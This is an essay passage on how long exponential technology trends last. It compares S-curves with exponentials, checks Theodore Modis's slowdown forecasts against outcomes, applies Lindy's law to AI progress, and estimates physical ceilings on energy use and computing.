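The tests also cover only costs, not records of performance such as bomb yields or vehicle speeds. Costs can keep falling after performance has stopped improving, as they did for many products. Farmer and Lafond found that costs tended to fall less than the trend predicted over horizons of more than eleven years, although few of their series were long enough to test this.

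### An early S-curve looks like an exponential

A random walk with drift can rise without limit, but a technology may have a ceiling. The growth rate of a logistic curve, r(1 − A/K), falls linearly with the share of the ceiling reached, A/K, so at 10 per cent of its ceiling the curve still grows at 90 per cent of its initial rate, r. The table compares the logistic curve with an exponential that starts the same way.

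| Share of ceiling reached | Growth rate compared with the exponential | Exponential is higher by | Growth still to come |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% lower | 1% | 100-fold |
| 10% | 10% lower | 11% | 10-fold |
| 25% | 25% lower | 33% | 4-fold |
| 50% | 50% lower | 100% | 2-fold |

Real data are far too noisy to reveal a difference of one-tenth in growth rates. If a technology improved by 10 per cent a year, with yearly shocks as large as those in solar prices, a forecaster would need about 900 years of data to tell that rate from 9 per cent with reasonable confidence. By the time a slowdown is obvious, the technology has usually covered much of the distance to its ceiling.

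The physicist Theodore Modis regards every exponential as the early part of an S-curve. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), he suggests that most people would accept a 15 per cent gap between the two curves as clear evidence of an S-curve. The gap reaches that size at 13 per cent of the ceiling, when the quantity can still grow nearly eightfold.

We can know that growth has a ceiling without knowing where it is. Modis fitted one S-curve to world population since 1900 and another to population since the time of Christ. The first was clearly levelling off, but the second had covered only 23 per cent of its course by 2000. That implies a ceiling of about 26 billion people, although the chapter gives 1.75 trillion. He reports an uncertainty of up to 75 per cent in either direction. Both curves fit the population figures well, so the forecast depends almost entirely on which years one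 includes.

### Modis's forecasts of a slowdown

Modis objected in particular to Kurzweil's chart of American economic output, which Kurzweil called exponential because the correlation was close to 1. High correlation is weak evidence, because any two rising straight lines are perfectly correlated even if one is nearly flat and the other nearly vertical. Modis found that an S-curve fit the data more closely. Its chi-squared, which measures how far a curve misses the data, was 1,112, compared with 3,250 for the exponential.

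He was right about the correlation, but his own curve doesn't fit well either. If a curve is correct and the assumed errors are realistic, chi-squared should be close to the number of data points, which here is about 80. The S-curve fit better than the other curve, but it has an extra parameter, and the hindcasting studies show that a better fit to past data can do little to improve predictions.

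Modis made several predictions that we can now check.

| Modis's forecast | What followed |
|---|---|
| American output grows ever more slowly from 2013 | Growth of about 2.4% a year in 2013–2025, up from 1.8% in 2000–2013 |
| Transistors per processor rise at most eightfold | A rise of more than twentyfold by 2021 |
| Internet use stays near 72% of people in the United States and 67% in the European Union | About 90% in both by 2022 |
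| Internet use elsewhere levels off at 33% within ten years | More than 60% by 2022 |
| Versions of Windows replace one another ever faster after Windows XP | Windows 10 lasted six years, longer than XP |

All five forecasts predicted a slowdown too early. Intel's largest processors had 2.6 billion transistors in about 2011, and the transistor forecast allowed for three more doublings, to about 21 billion. Apple put 57 billion on one piece of silicon in 2021. Modis was right that growth would slow, but the ceiling was much higher than he thought. American output has also grown more slowly since 2000 than in the half-century before, so extending the earlier exponential from 2000 would have overestimated it.

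He had one notable success. In the late 1980s, when others feared that AIDS would spread without limit, he fitted an S-curve to American data up to 1988. The curve levelled off at 2.3 per cent of all deaths in the 1990s, which is about what happened. He attributes this to society's ability to regulate itself. A simpler explanation is that the number of people likely to catch the disease limits an epidemic. No similar limit held potential internet use to 33 per cent.

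In a reply published with Modis's chapter, Kurzweil objects that his law covers only the capacity and price-performance of information technologies, not economic output, epidemics or numbers of internet users. He says that even the transistor count measures just one method of computing. Kurzweil claims that new methods take over from old ones, but Modis answers that such a series of S-curves forms a larger S-curve, which also levels off. An early part of that larger curve would look exponential too, so the existing data cannot show who is right.

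In his reply, Kurzweil defends his law by limiting it to information technology. With that limit, the law gives no reason to expect exponential growth in weapons, vehicles or biology, except where computing drives that growth.

### Solar power and other trends that continued

Edition after edition of the International Energy Agency's World Energy Outlook projected that yearly solar construction would level off from that year on, but it kept rising. Astral Codex Ten describes a chart by A. E. Hoekstra that compares each year's projections with the solar capacity actually built. However, many of these projections were scenarios of what existing policies would achieve, not forecasts of what governments and companies would do next.

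Extending the trend would also have been wrong by a large margin, in the opposite direction. Farmer and Lafond calculated that solar energy had grown by 42.5 per cent a year between 1983 and 2013, and that at this rate it would supply 20 per cent of the world's energy by 2027. They contrasted this with an optimistic scenario from the International Energy Agency, in which solar panels would supply 16 per cent of the world's electricity in 2050.

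Solar generation grew about 15-fold from 2013 to 2024, or 28 per cent a year, compared with 49-fold under the old trend. Solar supplied roughly 3 per cent of the world's energy in 2024, rather than the 8 per cent the trend predicted. But its share of electricity rose from under 1 per cent to 7 per cent, and would pass 16 per cent before 2035 even if the share grew only half as fast from now on. The exponential and the official scenario were both wrong, but the exponential was the more useful guide to how important solar power would become.

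Farmer and Lafond note that a forecast made in 1980 by extrapolating the growth of nuclear power production would have been far too optimistic. For decades, American expert forecasts also underestimated the cost of nuclear power by a factor of about three.

Astral Codex Ten shows that United Nations forecasts of birth rates resemble the solar forecasts. In countries with falling birth rates, the UN kept expecting the decline to ease soon, but it continued. In each of these cases, forecasters were right that a trend had to end but had no good reason to expect it to end so soon. The S-curve fitted to AI task lengths failed in this way within months. The forum post *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* likewise lists real constraints on AI, such as data and the time experiments take, but does not calculate when they would stop progress.

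### How long does an unexplained trend last?

If nobody understands why a trend exists, its age may be the only clue to how long it will last. Under Lindy's law, such a trend will probably last about as long again as it already has. Scott Alexander applied this rule to AI in the Astral Codex Ten post. He dated the current era of AI progress from 2019, which made it seven years old, and estimated a 22 per cent chance that the trend would end within another two years.

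He did not show the calculation, but a simple argument gives the same figure. Suppose a trend has lasted t years, and we are equally likely to be observing it at any point in its life. The fraction f of its life that has already passed is then equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, and its total life is t/f. The trend ends within d more years if t/f is less than t + d, which means that f is greater than t/(t + d). The probability of this is

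1 − t/(t + d) = d/(t + d).

With t = 7 and d = 2, the probability is 2/9, or 22 per cent. It reaches one half when d equals t, so the trend has an even chance of lasting another seven years.

This applies to the median remaining life. Alexander writes that a process will continue "on average" for as long as it has lasted, but under this formula the average remaining life is infinite, because a few trends last extremely long. He assumes that lifetimes follow a Pareto distribution, in which the chance of lasting beyond a time T is proportional to 1/T^α. The calculation above uses an α of 1. For the average remaining life to be seven years, α would have to be 2, and the chance of the trend ending within two years would then be 1 − (7/9)², or about 40 per cent.

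The result also depends on when the trend began. Starting in 2017, when Alexander says AI began to improve dramatically, gives an 18 per cent chance that the trend would end within two years of his writing. If the trend is the faster growth in task length since 2024, it was only about two years old when he wrote, and the chance was 50 per cent.

The rule's most doubtful assumption is that we are observing the trend at a random moment in its life. People often study a trend because it has recently become spectacular, which may happen late in its life. The rule also implies that the yearly chance of a trend ending falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is the trend's age. That is reasonable for a process that may have no limit, but wrong for growth towards a fixed ceiling, because each doubling uses up some of the remaining room.

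Averaged over a trend's whole life, the rule is right by definition, because the last two-ninths of any trend make up 22 per cent of its life and the second half makes up 50 per cent. But a forecaster can't use the rule to tell where in its life a particular trend is. The speed record for crewed vehicles had been rising for 140 years by 1969, so the rule gave a 7 per cent chance that its growth would end within ten years. The record has not risen since. A forecaster who knew how much fuel a faster rocket would need, and how little money governments were prepared to spend on one, could have made a better prediction.

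Alexander agrees that understanding the cause of a trend is best and offers the rule only as a fallback. The rule shows that someone who knows nothing about a trend has no grounds for expecting it to end immediately. But people know a good deal about AI, including how fast spending and computing power are growing, and this should count for more than the trend's age.

### Physical ceilings

Bomb yields and aircraft speeds stopped growing before they reached physical limits. Those limits are still useful for working out the latest date at which a trend can end.

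World energy use grew by 2.6 per cent a year from 1965 to 2013, according to Farmer and Lafond. The physicist Tom Murphy has popularised a calculation that assumes growth of 2.3 per cent a year, at which energy use grows tenfold every century. People now use energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts (trillion watts), and the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. At 2.3 per cent a year, energy use would exceed the absorbed sunlight in a little under 400 years.

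Almost all the energy people use ends up as heat. The planet gets rid of heat by radiating it into space, and the radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature. If human energy use adds W terawatts of heat, the average surface temperature in kelvins becomes roughly

288 × (1 + W/120,000)^(1/4).

The 20 terawatts of energy people use today warm the Earth's surface by about a hundredth of a degree, far less than greenhouse gases do. If energy use grew by 2.3 per cent a year, waste heat alone would add about 1 °C after 200 years and 10 °C after 300, and the oceans would boil after about 410. Using sunlight that the Earth would have absorbed anyway adds little heat, but energy use would reach the total supply of sunlight at nearly the same date. Moving industry into space would postpone the limit to about 1,350 years from now, when energy use would equal the Sun's output.

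The limits on computing are closer. The gates of today's smallest transistors are about 12 nanometres long, and a gate of 1 nanometre would be only a few atoms long. Shrinking transistors twelvefold in both length and width would fit 144 times as many into the same area, or about seven doublings. At one doubling every three years, that would take about 20 years, but electrons leaking through such thin barriers would probably stop the shrinking earlier. Stacking transistors in layers avoids this limit but makes heat harder to remove.

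Energy sets another limit. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit at room temperature takes at least 2.9 × 10^−21 joules. Nvidia's B200 chip draws about 1,000 watts and performs 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so each operation uses about 150 million times that minimum. If one operation erases about a thousand bits, it uses about 150,000 times the minimum for erasing them. The number of calculations chips perform per unit of energy has recently doubled about every two and a half years. At that rate, chips would reach the limit in 40 to 70 years.

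In his reply to Modis, Kurzweil estimates that physics allows computing to improve by a further "trillions fold". That is about 40 doublings, which would take a century at one doubling every two and a half years. Improving that much would probably require circuits that avoid erasing information. Landauer's principle allows such circuits, but they exist only as small prototypes.

| Ceiling | Assumed growth | Time until it binds |
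|---|---|---|
| Transistor gates a few atoms long | Density doubles every 3 years | About 20 years |
| Minimum energy for erasing bits | Efficiency doubles every 2.5 years | 40–70 years |
| Waste heat adds 1 °C | Energy use rises 2.3% a year | About 200 years |
| Waste heat boils the oceans | Energy use rises 2.3% a year | About 410 years |
| Total output of the Sun | Energy use rises 2.3% a year | About 1,350 years |

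Electricity supply could limit computing before the energy needed to erase bits does. Data centres used roughly 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity in 2024. If their use doubled every three years while the world's supply stayed the same, they would use nearly all of it in 2042, after six doublings.
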